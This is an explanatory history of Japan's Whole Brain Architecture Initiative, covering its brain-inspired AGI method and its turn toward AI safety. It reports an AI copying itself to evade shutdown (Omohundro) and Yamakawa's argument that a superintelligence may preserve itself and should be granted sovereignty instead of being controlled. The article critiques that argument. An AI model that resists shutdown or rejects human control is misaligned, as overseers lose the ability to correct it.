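# Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and its turn from brain-inspired AGI to safety

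## The founding of the initiative and its first years, 2013 to 2019

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI, 全脳アーキテクチャ・イニシアティブ) is a nonprofit in Tokyo that set out to build human-like artificial general intelligence by copying the layout of the brain. A group of Japanese AI researchers founded it in August 2015, and one of them, Hiroshi Yamakawa, chairs it. In its first years it valued the brain mainly as a shortcut to general intelligence. Safety was a theme from the start and became more important later.

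Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the range of intellectual tasks a person can, including tasks its makers never planned for. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, because a machine as good at AI research as its makers could build better machines. AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A standard example is the risk from a superintelligence with goals hostile to human ones.

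### From shogi to a study group

Yamakawa came to AI from physics. In *Full Transcript* (2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, he recalls that as a student in the 1980s he could not accept the AI of the time, in which programmers described the world in symbols and wrote rules for manipulating them. He returned to AI in 1989 because of neural networks, which learn from data through many simple connected units. He wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992.

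From about 2007 he also worked with brain scientists at RIKEN, a national research institute, on shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess. The project used neuroscience experiments to study intuition in the game, according to Dentsu-ho's *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* (2015) ("When AI surpasses humanity, what will happen?"), an interview in an advertising-industry magazine. In later slides, Yamakawa divided a professional's intuition into quickly grasping the position, which he placed in the frontal lobe and the precuneus, and generating promising moves, which he placed in the basal ganglia. WBAI would try to divide intelligence as a whole into functions in the same way and locate each one in the brain.

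A 2012 AGI conference in Oxford prompted Hiroshi Yamakawa to start organising in Japan, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015). In the summer of 2013 he began talks with Yuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had begun to work well, and neuroscientists were producing detailed maps of brain connections. The three wanted to know whether brain-like AI had become feasible. They held their first open seminar on 19 December 2013.

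The initiative quickly found an audience. Naoya Arakawa, an AI researcher close to the group, wrote in *AGI in Japan, 2014* (2014) that recent seminars in Tokyo were drawing about 200 people, although AGI research in Japan was still grass-roots and had no major funding. Kawakami, the chairman of Dwango, attended the third seminar. Dwango was an internet company best known for the video site Nico Nico Douga, but it also ran matches between shogi professionals and computers, and Kawakami had watched the professionals find it harder and harder to win. He decided to pay for a laboratory. Yamakawa became its director, and he describes it as a long-term investment that was not expected to make an early profit. He dates its opening to October 2014, while *Thought on Architecture* (2015), on Arakawa's blog, gives November.

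The nonprofit followed in August 2015. Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi were its vice-chairs, and Takahashi also worked on its software. In *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, Arakawa and Yamakawa write that it supports research more than it conducts it, by providing seminars, hackathons, teaching materials and software platforms for others to use. WBAI objected when the business daily *Nikkei* presented it as a consortium of Dwango, the University of Tokyo and others. In a post excerpted on the bookmarking site Hatena, it explained that its officers had their main jobs at such places, but an independent board set its policy and its accounts were separate. WBAI also promised in the post that it would, as a rule, make its AI technology fully public.

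### The bet on the brain

At the second seminar, Ichisugi (2014) argued in *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The Cerebral Cortex and Deep Learning") that it was time to try to model how the main organs involved in intelligence work together. Nobody had such a model, but researchers already had imperfect models of the individual organs, each a kind of learning machine. The cerebellum resembled a perceptron, a simple neural network. The basal ganglia and the amygdala resembled reinforcement learners, and the hippocampus resembled a memory that can recall a whole pattern from a part of it. There were several candidate models for the cerebral cortex. Ichisugi considered the brain the shortest and surest route to a machine that can do human work, and compared the method to building a good aeroplane with hints from birds.

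Three years later, Yamakawa (2017) formally stated the idea as the "central hypothesis" in *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The Whole Brain Architecture Approach"), a lecture for Kobe University. The hypothesis is that the brain gets its abilities by combining learning machines, each with a well-defined function, in a set way, and that engineers can build a general intelligence at or above the human level by imitating that combination with artificial learning machines.

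Engineers can connect learning modules in an enormous number of ways, and Yamakawa noted in his slides that a good one is hard to find. The practical argument for copying the brain is that it is the one working example of general intelligence, so its wiring shows a combination that is known to succeed. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a later paper from the initiative, describes this as narrowing the design space. Yamakawa's rule was to begin with the coarsest possible model and add detail only where the system needed it, and he did not aim to simulate the brain neuron by neuron. The guide would be the mesoscopic connectome, a map of connections between groups of neurons, which he thought engineers could match to a design with hundreds of learning modules.

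Ichisugi's slides show where the case for this approach was weak in 2014. He wrote "deep learning" next to the visual cortex, but "state transition machine?" next to the prefrontal cortex, which matters most for planning, and "chart parser?" (a program that works out the grammar of sentences) next to the language areas. The question marks are on the abilities that most separate people from other animals. He also warned that simply imitating the brain would probably not give good performance. Yamakawa made a similar admission in his lecture. He listed single techniques that engineers have taken from living things, such as quiet train pantographs modelled on owls and image-recognition networks modelled on the visual system. For whole integrated systems, he wrote "No examples?"

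The founders were optimistic. After about a year and a half of seminars, Ichisugi wrote in slides on AIST's website that he personally sensed no great obstacle to imitating the architecture of the whole brain. He then returned to his own model of the cortex for two years because he considered it the biggest bottleneck. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that deep learning could partly explain about half of what the neocortex does, and suggested, "for argument's sake", that a third of the work was done.

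### A target of 2030

WBAI's vision is "to create a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity". Its mission is to develop whole brain architecture openly, so that human-friendly AGI becomes a public good for everyone. Its values are Study (deepen and spread expertise), Imagine (broaden views through public dialogue) and Build (create AGI through open collaboration).

The initiative's official goal was human-like AGI by around 2030, a date it reached by averaging the estimates of the people involved. Yamakawa had given an earlier date, 2023, in a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in about 2011 or 2012. His abstract in *The Future of AI*, for a talk at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, repeats the 2030 target, although the same paragraph calls the arrival of AGI more likely after 2030. The date seems to have been as much a deadline to work towards as a forecast. Yamakawa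 made a similar point in the 2017 interview, when he said that an organisation that promotes AGI was not going to announce that it might take a hundred years.

### The turn to hobbyists in 2016

WBAI first planned to gradually build a community of researchers around the approach. It could not find enough of them in Japan, so it looked abroad in 2015. Its members and others in the Japanese AGI community talked with foreign groups about an open, international AGI organisation. OpenAI launched at the end of that year as a nonprofit meant to counterbalance companies such as Google, and by Arakawa's account this apparently ended the talks.

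People at WBAI also worried that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, would soon reach AGI by a route somewhat like their own. Arakawa sketched a scenario in which it did so by 2018. A long-term programme to encourage brain-inspired research made little sense if a rich competitor was about to reach AGI first.

In April 2016 Dwango's laboratory held a hackathon on Life in Silico, a simulated world in which AI agents could learn, and about 150 people took part. In his lecture, Yamakawa described the software as a simulator for the thousand days in which an AI grows to the age of three. The turnout persuaded WBAI that hobbyist engineers could supply the labour that professional researchers had not. It held another hackathon in July, on networks that learn by predicting their next input, and formed a developers' community, SIG-WBA, which talked on Slack and met every other week. At a further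 hackathon at Keio University in October, participants built on a simple brain-like prototype connected to a virtual environment. WBAI's new target was 10,000 engineers. Yamakawa told his audience that if enough people added parts to a common brain-like framework, AGI might be finished before anyone noticed.

The framework had a technical basis in BriCA, a platform that Itaya, Takahashi and colleagues designed to connect and run any number of learning modules (*Brain-inspired Computing Architecture (BriCA)*, 2015). But BriCA did not specify which modules to connect. At the end of 2016, Arakawa conceded that WBAI had yet to develop the basic architecture, derived from the connectome, that was supposed to be the core of its approach and attract researchers and engineers. He considered this a bigger problem than WBAI's lack of staff to examine the learning environments that Google, OpenAI and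 GoodAI had released. This is one participant's view, but as an insider he had little reason to overstate the gap. Volunteers could write modules and train agents in a simulator, but they could not test whether the brain's layout helped without that architecture.

### The case for a human-like and public AGI

In August 2015, the month WBAI was founded, Yamakawa was already discussing the dangers of AI in an interview with Dentsu-ho. He cited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's warning that a machine with the simple goal of winning at chess might copy itself over the internet, so that being switched off would not stop it from accumulating knowledge. It might also seize more computing power. Yamakawa also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on designing an AI's values and containing it, and said people needed to work out how to control AI before it overtook them.

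By 2017 Yamakawa was arguing that making AI resemble the brain could help make it safe. A slide from the Kobe lecture links brain-like AI with six of the eight principles for AI development that a Japanese study group drew up in 2016, including transparency, controllability, safety and accountability but not security or privacy. The slide doesn't explain how a brain-like design would produce these benefits. Yamakawa gave more of his reasoning in a Future of Life Institute interview that April. He argued that an AI modelled on the human brain should be easier to give human behaviour and values, and that people should find it comparatively easy to communicate with, even once it surpassed them. His example was an AI that looks after children and so has to understand what a child feels. He considered this the same thing as value alignment.

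He had pointed out the weakness in this himself. In 2015 he told Dentsu-ho that if the approach worked, the first human-level AGI would resemble a brain, but the resemblance would not necessarily last once AI began to design its own successors. He expected that stage to be short, telling the institute that going from human-level AI to an intelligence equal to all of humanity might take a few days or a few months. On those assumptions, brain-likeness could make the first AGI easier to live with but offer little protection against its successors.

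Openness was the other half of the safety case. Yamakawa hoped that if many people built the system together on a shared platform, it would be hard for anyone to claim it for themselves, and everyone would benefit. This fits badly with his account of existential risk in the same interview. He compared the technological future to a small room full of bombs, where the danger grows with the number of people able to set one off, and he feared the moment when the power to destroy humanity becomes "democratized". Yet in his Kobe slides he promoted Life in Silico as a step towards "the democratisation of AGI". He had partial remedies in mind, including a network kill switch, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and international control. None of these was based on the brain, and a kill switch is harder to enforce on software that anyone can download.

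The Future of Life Institute published the *Asilomar AI Principles* in February 2017. The 23 principles came out of an invitation-only conference on beneficial AI, which Matsuo attended, and cover research, ethics and longer-term issues. When WBAI announced the Japanese version, it wrote that the principles had greatly influenced its thinking and that it had helped with the translation. Its concern with safety predated them, however, as Yamakawa had promised in 2015 that WBAI would pursue AGI with safety in mind.

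The initiative depended on Dwango more than its separate accounts suggested. In March 2019 Dwango, whose business was in a slump, closed its AI laboratory, which housed WBAI's office. The nonprofit had to move into space that Garm, a start-up working on AGI and robotics, let it use. By then WBAI had begun work on the missing blueprint, which it called the brain reference architecture.

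## The brain reference architecture: a method for designing software from anatomy

WBAI needed a blueprint that volunteers could build from, and over several years of trying it had learned why writing one was hard. In a 2021 announcement from the University of Tokyo, Yamakawa named three obstacles. Few people know both neuroscience and software development, and training more is hard. There is too much research on the whole brain for one person to turn into a design. Designers also have to choose how much detail to copy.

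Neuroscientists know much about how the parts of the brain connect, especially in rodents, but they can explain what a circuit computes in only a few regions. They usually identify a circuit's function by recording neurons and looking for activity that matches something in the outside world. A place cell in the hippocampus, for example, fires only when the animal is in a particular spot. Most circuits carry mixtures of signals with no such obvious match. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa proposed starting from the wiring instead and working out what it could be computing.

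A brain reference architecture (BRA) is a standard description of brain anatomy and the functions it may compute. People who know neuroscience write the BRA, and programmers use it as a specification, so nobody has to be an expert in both fields.

### Recording the anatomy

The anatomical half of a BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph. Its nodes are circuits, and its arrows, called connections, represent bundles of nerve fibres. A circuit can be as large as the whole visual cortex or as small as a "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of nearly the same type in one region.

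Yamakawa chose this lower limit so that the signal from each uniform circuit could become one variable that a piece of software passes to another. He treats all the neurons in such a circuit as sending one kind of signal, because a receiving neuron can chemically identify the type of neuron that contacts it. Whole organs would be too coarse to reproduce behaviour, and modelling the chemistry inside each neuron would use far more computing power.

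Each entry can also give the species, the neurotransmitter, the number of cells or fibres and the papers that support it. The data have large gaps. In 2021 no comprehensive count of human neurons by region existed, and the BIF used mainly human data for the neocortex but drew heavily on monkeys and rodents for the rest. The resulting blueprint for a human-like mind, which Yamakawa called "chimeric", does not match the brain of any one species.

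### From wiring to function

The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). It adapts a standard software engineering diagram in which boxes represent functions and lines represent the data passed between them. Each box in an HCD also corresponds to a circuit in the BIF.

Yamakawa uses the basal ganglia, in their role as a reinforcement learner, as an example. In the HCD, one part of the striatum calculates the value of possible actions. The substantia nigra calculates the difference between expected and actual reward, and its dopamine signal carries that error to the other components. Neuroscientists had already proposed what this circuit does. WBAI developed the structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID) method for regions where they have not.

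The designers begin by surveying the anatomy around a region and entering it in the BIF. At the same time, they settle the region's exact borders and overall function, and check that at least one component diagram could turn its inputs into its outputs. Next they break the overall function into smaller ones, in as many ways as they can think of that fit the wiring. They then reject the candidates that contradict findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development, and add the remaining diagrams to the BRA.

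The method treats the brain as if an engineer had designed it. Yamakawa conceded that this might not work, but argued that the brain's mechanisms often serve a purpose because evolution has selected them. That is a good reason to expect a circuit to do something useful, but less reason to expect the work to divide neatly into components with one job each, as a programmer needs.

### Building and judging the software

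Networks of learning modules often behave differently from what their designers intended, and the problem grows with the number of modules. Yamakawa proposes that developers first build the whole system from simple parts that follow fixed rules. They then replace these parts with learning modules one at a time and check that the system still behaves as the HCD specifies.

Yamakawa judges how brain-like the result is in two ways. "Adequacy" is how well the BRA matches neuroscience, and "fidelity" is how well the software matches the BRA. The tests of fidelity compare the software's structure with the BIF, the behaviour of its components with the HCD, and their activity with recordings from real neurons. He lists the performance of the whole system alongside these, and suggests damaging part of the software to see whether it fails as a patient with a brain injury would.

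Only some of these tests help show whether the HCD is right. A program that follows a mistaken diagram perfectly still has high fidelity, and it may even perform well, since engineers often solve problems in ways the brain doesn't. The comparisons with neural activity and brain injuries are more informative because they use evidence that the designers did not write into the specification.

### A worked example: the hippocampus as a navigator

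The fullest example concerns the hippocampal formation, a group of connected structures that support memory and navigation. It builds on a study by Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues (2020), *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex of Hippocampal Formation*. Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. Fukawa and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, drew the circuit and asked which part could do this calculation.

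They started with seven candidates, all of which contain grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations, providing a kind of coordinate system. Five were in the medial entorhinal cortex, a gateway to the hippocampus. These were layer II's stellate cells, its pyramidal cells, layer III, and the upper and lower halves of layer V. The other two were the neighbouring presubiculum and parasubiculum. Whichever part does the calculation must send its result to the hippocampus, where visual information can correct it. The pyramidal cells of layer II and the upper half of layer V have no route there, which left five candidates.

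The calculation also needs a forecast of the animal's speed, which Fukawa and colleagues had traced by a similar elimination to layer III or the lower half of layer V. The presubiculum and parasubiculum receive no connection from either, so the researchers ruled them out. They also ruled out the lower half of layer V, partly by assuming that one region would not both make the forecast and use it. This left the stellate cells of layer II and layer III, and the known wiring could not distinguish between them. The requirement for an input for current speed did not help, because nobody knew where in the brain that signal originates. The researchers proposed experiments that might decide between the two.

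Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021), in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, then designed a model of the wider circuit. They began with an engineering technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), with which a robot builds a map while working out where it is on it. The robot holds a belief, bel(xₜ), that gives a probability to each position x at time t, and updates it at every step:

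bel(xₜ) = η p(yₜ | xₜ) ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ) bel(xₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

The integral updates the old belief to account for the robot's movement, u. The term p(yₜ | xₜ) then gives more weight to positions where the robot would be likely to get its actual sensor readings, y, and η makes the probabilities add up to one. Taniguchi and colleagues assigned the prediction mainly to layer II of the entorhinal cortex and the comparison with observation to layer III. They also listed path integration under layer II, although the earlier process of elimination had left layer III as a possibility.

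They chose an overall function that combines two views of the world and predicts what each will show next. One view is map-like and relies on distant landmarks, while the other is centred on the viewer and relies on nearby objects. They divided the work as follows.

| Circuit | Function in the model |
|---|---|
| Postrhinal cortex (input) | Map-like view, with distant landmarks |
| Perirhinal cortex (input) | Viewer-centred view, with nearby objects |
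| Retrosplenial cortex (input) | Speed of turning |
| Medial entorhinal cortex, layers II and III | Position and heading |
| Lateral entorhinal cortex, layers II and III | Summary of the viewer-centred view |
| Dentate gyrus and CA3 | Memory of the place, combining both views |
| CA1 | Kind of place (one part) and cluster of positions (the other) |
| Subiculum | The state of CA1 a moment earlier |
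| Parasubiculum | Position a moment earlier, returned to the medial entorhinal cortex |
| Deep layers of the entorhinal cortex | Predictions of the next views |

The mathematics conflicted with the anatomy in two ways. The model is a probabilistic generative model, which describes how hidden causes, such as a position, produce observations. Its arrows may not form loops, but the hippocampal circuit is full of them. Inferring a cause also requires passing information backwards along the arrows, but nerve fibres carry signals essentially one way. Taniguchi and colleagues solved these problems by sorting the connections into two groups, one for inferring causes and one for generating predictions, and by letting a loop take one step of time. They used the known direction of processing to sort the connections at the border with the neocortex. They could not do this inside the hippocampus, so they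 followed the equations of SLAM there.

The anatomy did change the engineering. In ordinary SLAM, the new position follows directly from the old one, but in the model the information travels from the entorhinal cortex through the dentate gyrus, CA3, CA1, the subiculum and the parasubiculum before it returns. The model also holds a queue of five positions, from two steps in the past to two in the future. The queue represents how cells in the real circuit fire in sequence for past, present and future positions within each cycle of a brain rhythm.

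Taniguchi and colleagues did not carry out the full SCID procedure. They produced one plausible HCD, although the method calls for many, and only partly completed the step of rejecting rivals. The earlier search for path integration is therefore the clearest case of anatomy ruling out designs. The researchers also left out some known connections to keep the model workable, and chose an engineering solution where the neuroscience was uncertain.

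They also did not implement or simulate the model. They argued that it was feasible because SLAM already works and their design extends it. That argument supports the parts they borrowed, but not the queue or the merging of the two views, which most SLAM systems lack. They supplied pseudo-code and left the choice of probability distributions, and the use of the model on a robot, for later. They suggested an animal test in which blocking the pathway that carries information about nearby objects should disturb the speed signals in layer V. A University of Tokyo publication list includes a 2023 conference paper, with Taniguchi and Yamakawa among its authors, on implementing the hippocampal model and checking its effectiveness.

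The larger plan, set out in *A whole brain probabilistic generative model* (2022), is to connect many such models as modules for different brain regions and train them together, so that a robot can keep learning from what it senses and does. The Neuro-SERKET toolkit would let separate teams write the modules. The paper covers the rationale, the state of the individual modules and the problems in joining them, so it is closer to a research programme than to a working architecture.

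### How much the anatomy settles

The main objection to the method is that one wiring diagram is compatible with many computations. Fukawa and colleagues carefully eliminated candidates and still ended with two, even though they were working on one of the best-studied circuits in the brain.

The constraint is looser in *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2022), which applied SCID to how listeners divide speech into phonemes and words. The available maps of the human auditory cortex were too coarse, so the study used the finer divisions known from other primates. Information about the direction of processing was only partial, and the study treated every connection between regions as two-way. A diagram with only two-way connections rules out few designs. This study, too, produced a single HCD.

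Yamakawa accepts that anatomy will not determine a single design. His database is meant to accept competing HCDs, even contradictory ones, as long as each could perform its function and fits the recorded anatomy and activity. Neuroscientists often have hypotheses they cannot yet decide between, and choosing too early might discard the right one. This is sensible as science, but it weakens the engineering case, which was that copying the brain would reduce the number of designs to try. If each of ten regions had two competing HCDs, and developers could combine them freely, there would be 1,024 designs to try for the whole system.

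He expects some of the sorting to happen later, in what he calls merge development. Suppose two teams write programs for different tasks, and both programs contain a component for the same circuit. The teams can see from the shared BIF that the components correspond, and can either keep the one with higher fidelity or write a new algorithm that has the strengths of both. This step matters because a program built from one HCD tends to handle only the task assumed in that HCD. Developers can use the BIF to find which parts to merge, but not to work out how to write the merged algorithm. Merge development was still a plan in 2021.

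### The roadmap and what exists

Yamakawa's 2021 paper set four undated milestones on the way to AGI: a BIF for almost the whole brain, HCDs for almost the whole brain, integrated software with the same coverage, and finally a search for general intelligence by running and adjusting that software in a virtual environment. He allowed that something might still be missing when all the parts worked together, and expected the gap to become visible then. He and six co-authors returned to the subject in a technical report, *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (2023).

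A government grant supports this work by Yamakawa, Akira Taniguchi and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji from June 2022 to March 2027. According to the *2022 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, the team found it impractical to build BIF data by hand and first tried to extract connections from the figures in papers. When large language models became available, it switched to extracting them from the text. Because of this change, it had little usable BIF data at the end of that fiscal year.

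The project went better the following year. According to KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, the team added data from about 250 papers to its database and worked on ways to check whether the extracted information was credible. It also began to prepare language models to help design and check HCDs. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) was still a plan for covering the whole brain, so the project was then working towards its first milestone.

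WBAI's website for publishing the results, the Brain Reference Architecture Editorial System (BRAES), lets researchers submit BRA data for review, much as they would submit a paper to a journal. The team finished a first version in the 2022 fiscal year, well ahead of schedule, because it wanted outside researchers to help write HCDs. A year later it was rebuilding the site for a new data format and had not yet released the data. The standard also kept changing, and Yamakawa, who first issued the *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (2022) in July 2022, had revised it four times by October 2024.

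By early 2023, BRA data existed for areas including the hippocampal formation and the amygdala, and WBAI's researchers have also worked on eye movements and speech. These are separate regions and functions, some way short of a whole brain. For eye movements, the team wrote a BRA for active vision, in which the brain chooses where to look, implemented it mainly with reinforcement learning, and confirmed that the software could perform a task that involves shifting the gaze.

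WBAI also tried to attract contributors through international workshops. The first took place online in July 2024, and its call for participants advertised four presentations, a tutorial on making BRA data and a talk by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya on a Japanese digital-brain project. The *2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* was held to share BRA data and papers describing them. People could attend in person or online, and the workshop was part of a hackathon for the research programme that funds the grant.

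The third milestone, integrated software, looks the most distant. In 2025 the team wrote that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2025) responds with a framework to guide developers from a design to its evaluation. The team was still working on how to build and test such systems four years after the method paper and five years before WBAI's target date for AGI.

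The project had little funding for its scope. The grant totals ¥74.36 million over almost five years, or about ¥15 million a year. WBAI also sought monthly donations on academist, a Japanese crowdfunding site for research, in a campaign that was to run from October 2022 to October 2025. The page for one of its updates, *2023年10月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告* (2023) ("WBAI research and development progress report, October 2023"), shows 31 progress reports, the latest from May 2025, and no supporters. Since supporters pay by the month, the count may exclude past donors.

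## From building AGI sooner to making it safe: what changed and when

The dates in this section come from papers, talks and public calls because WBAI's annual reports, which would be the best record of how its aims and spending changed, are not readily available on its website or in the Tokyo government's register of nonprofits. Only paying supporters can read the progress reports from its crowdfunding campaign. In April 2024 Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2024) announced in *2024年3月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告(0)* ("WBAI research and development progress report, March 2024") that they had not written the latest report because they had no supporters.

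### Dating the change

Warnings about AGI are older than the nonprofit. In a 2014 conference paper, Ichisugi argued for building AGI because machines that could do human work would help make up for the productivity lost to an ageing population and limited resources. He added that AGI carried potential risks and would need suitable regulation. He looked to the brain for a way to build AGI, but relied on regulation to make it safe. By 2017 Yamakawa was also arguing that a brain-like AI would more easily share human values.

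By the end of 2019, Yamakawa was publicly discussing what would come after superintelligence. On 12 December he suggested on social media that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, might mark the limit of evolution's basic strategy of having many independent units diversify and compete locally. The evolutionary linguist Kazuo Okanoya replied that he had been reaching a similar view, and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase joined in. The discussion led to a seminar on "the end of the evolution of life and the world after the singularity", which WBAI announced for 19 March 2020 in a notice excerpted on Hatena.

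Safety was still not the main argument for the engineering. The subtitle of *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) is "Accelerating the development of artificial general intelligence by referring to the brain". When Yamakawa announced the standard BRA format that September, he did not list safety among its expected benefits, which were a computational understanding of the brain, the development of cognitive models and brain-like AI, and uses in psychiatry and in the study of how people interact with artificial agents.

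A new reason for building brain-like systems became prominent at the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative sometime between September 2021 and July 2024. In the July 2024 call for its first international workshop, the Initiative recommended such systems for their "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility". Interpretability is how well people can understand how a system reaches its results. The Initiative also wrote that the approach could "bridge the gap" to AGI, which might mean either reaching AGI or helping people deal with it. The government grant for the BRA work also has interpretability among its keywords, but KAKEN does not show when the team added it.

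### The effect of language models

Large language models are the most likely cause of the shift. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and systems like it soon handled a wide range of tasks even though their architecture was not modeled on the brain's. This undercut the founders' main argument, that the brain was the surest guide to general intelligence. Yamakawa did not give this reason in his 2024 paper or in the workshop call, so the connection is an inference.

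In an undated notice, also excerpted on Hatena, WBAI advertised recordings of an event on "the road to AGI from foundation models and brain science". The notice opens with the possibility that AGI will come from further development of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, including language models. In 2023 Takashi Omori, Yamakawa and colleagues proposed a roadmap for making language models interact with more emotion, based on how the amygdala produces fear and motivation. The roadmap reversed the founders' plan by starting with the language model and using the brain as a source of improvements to it.

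Language models can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2020 seminar came more than two years before ChatGPT, and AI safety was becoming a public subject in Japan for other reasons. WBAI's vice-chair, Takahashi (2024), lists some of the events in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, his slides for a talk in Yokohama. They include the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023, an international effort on AI rules that began under Japan's G7 presidency, and the opening of a national AI Safety Institute in 2024.

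Work on the older aim also continued. At a conference session that Yamakawa co-organised in May 2025, Ichisugi and colleagues (2025) presented *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* ("Design of a brain-like AGI architecture that acquires control programs for action, reasoning and dialogue through reinforcement learning"). Ichisugi had spent about five years on the prefrontal cortex, one of the regions he had marked with a question mark in 2014, and he planned to retire within the year. In the same session, Yamakawa and colleagues introduced their framework for building brain-like software. They begin their abstract by conceding that recent AI performs remarkably well, "yet modeling the human brain remains a crucial challenge", which is a scientific reason for the work and has little to do with speed or safety.

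### A bridge to superintelligence

Yamakawa (2024) set out the new case in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), a one-page paper for a symposium at Niigata University of International and Information Studies that lists WBAI as his only affiliation. He begins by predicting that autonomous AGI and superintelligence will appear in many forms in the near future. He writes that people may then struggle to control superintelligence, and that humanity's survival could be at risk. He describes alignment research as assuming that superintelligence is a tool for people to control, and he thinks this approach has limits. He does not estimate how likely control is to fail.

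He also writes that a superintelligence may act to preserve itself and achieve its goals, and may react to its situation in ways that amount to "feeling" pain or discomfort. (The quotation marks are his, and he means a cognitive reaction.) If such AIs appear, he argues, people should recognise them as a new species with its own sovereignty and dignity, because consistent ethics rules out discrimination.

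Yamakawa thinks the more realistic way to reduce existential risk is to accept superintelligence as a holder of rights and maintain good relations with it on equal terms. Each side would adjust to the other while respecting its sovereignty and dignity. He calls this "mutual alignment", in contrast to ordinary alignment, in which only the AI has to adjust.

Such a relationship needs trust, which he thinks a human-brain-like AGI could help build. It could think as a person does but at close to the speed of a superintelligence. People could also match its computations to activity in the human nervous system, and so interpret even states such as pain and empathy. He calls this "brain-based interpretability" and says it would also be useful for ordinary alignment. He suggests five roles for such an AGI.

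| Role | What the brain-like AGI would do |
|---|---|
| Explainer | Simulate human thought and behaviour so that other superintelligences can understand people |
| Messenger | Explain to people how other superintelligences think and what they have decided among themselves |
| Preserver | Carry on human culture, with values and a (virtual) body close to human ones |
| Successor | Live on as humanity's descendant, with human recognition and support |
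| Advocate | Argue among superintelligences for the survival and welfare of existing humans |

Yamakawa wants people to be ready to convert the earliest AGI systems into a human-brain-like form, whichever project builds them. He and his colleagues therefore planned to produce the design information for a human-brain-like AGI and publish it as soon as possible.

In 2021 the BRA was a specification for building AGI. By 2024 this argument had also made it a way to modify an AGI that somebody else had built, so WBAI's work could matter even if WBAI did not build AGI first. The argument also addresses Yamakawa's 2015 worry that later AI might not resemble the brain, since a bridge is useful precisely when the other systems are not brain-like.

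But Yamakawa leaves out the hardest parts. He gives no reason why a superintelligence that people cannot control would accept them as equals. The moral argument only gives people a reason to respect the AI. He also does not explain how the conversion would work. A language model has no components that correspond to brain circuits, so "converting" one might mean building a new system, and the model's owner would need a reason to allow it. The messenger would have to understand minds quite unlike a brain, and its resemblance to people would not help. The successor and the advocate could also come into conflict if humanity's digital descendants wanted something that living humans did not.

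### Whether brain-like means safe

The bridge argument assumes that a brain-like AGI would be on humanity's side, or at least that people could tell if it wasn't. Other researchers disagree about how much a brain-like design would improve safety.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) argues that neuroscience may help make AI safe in ways researchers have neglected. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. They cope with conditions far from anything they have experienced, explore the world safely, understand what others mean beyond the literal words, and cooperate. The paper attributes these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms.

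The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers brain-like AGI dangerous by default. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he argues that such an AGI, like the brain, would need a reward function, the rule that determines which outcomes a learning system treats as good. Its programmers could write any reward function they liked, and the wrong one would make the AGI "callously indifferent to human welfare". Byrnes says nobody yet knows what reward function, combined with what training environment and other design choices, would prevent this, and he reviews some ideas for solving the problem.

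These positions are closer than they look. Mineault and colleagues write that intelligence can drive lasting progress and well-being when it is coupled with cooperation and safety mechanisms, so they do not claim that brain-like intelligence is enough by itself. Byrnes argues that programmers could copy the brain's powerful learning machinery and leave out whatever makes people care about each other. The two sides disagree mostly about which parts of the brain engineers will copy, and whether anyone understands the important ones well enough.

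Byrnes's objection applies to WBAI's method. The component diagram for the basal ganglia includes a reward signal but does not specify what should count as a reward. A map of nerve fibres can show where the signal travels but not which events should trigger it, so a developer who followed the BRA exactly would still have to write the reward function. The initiative's work on the amygdala is more relevant to this problem because it deals with fear and motivation. But the stated aim of the 2023 roadmap was richer interaction, and a machine could show emotion convincingly without caring what happens to people.

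Brain-based interpretability offers a different kind of protection, since it might let people notice that an AGI was not kind but would not make it kind. This would work only if the software's activity closely matched the brain's and neuroscientists knew what that activity meant, which they do not yet know for most brain regions. Even an AGI that perfectly copied a human mind might lie or abuse its position, as people do, and it would have abilities no person has ever had.

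Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so no experiment can show who is right. On the arguments alone, Byrnes's objection seriously weakens Yamakawa's 2017 claim that a brain-like AI would more easily acquire human values. It is less damaging to the 2024 claim about interpretability, which depends on progress in neuroscience.

### WBAI in 2025 and 2026

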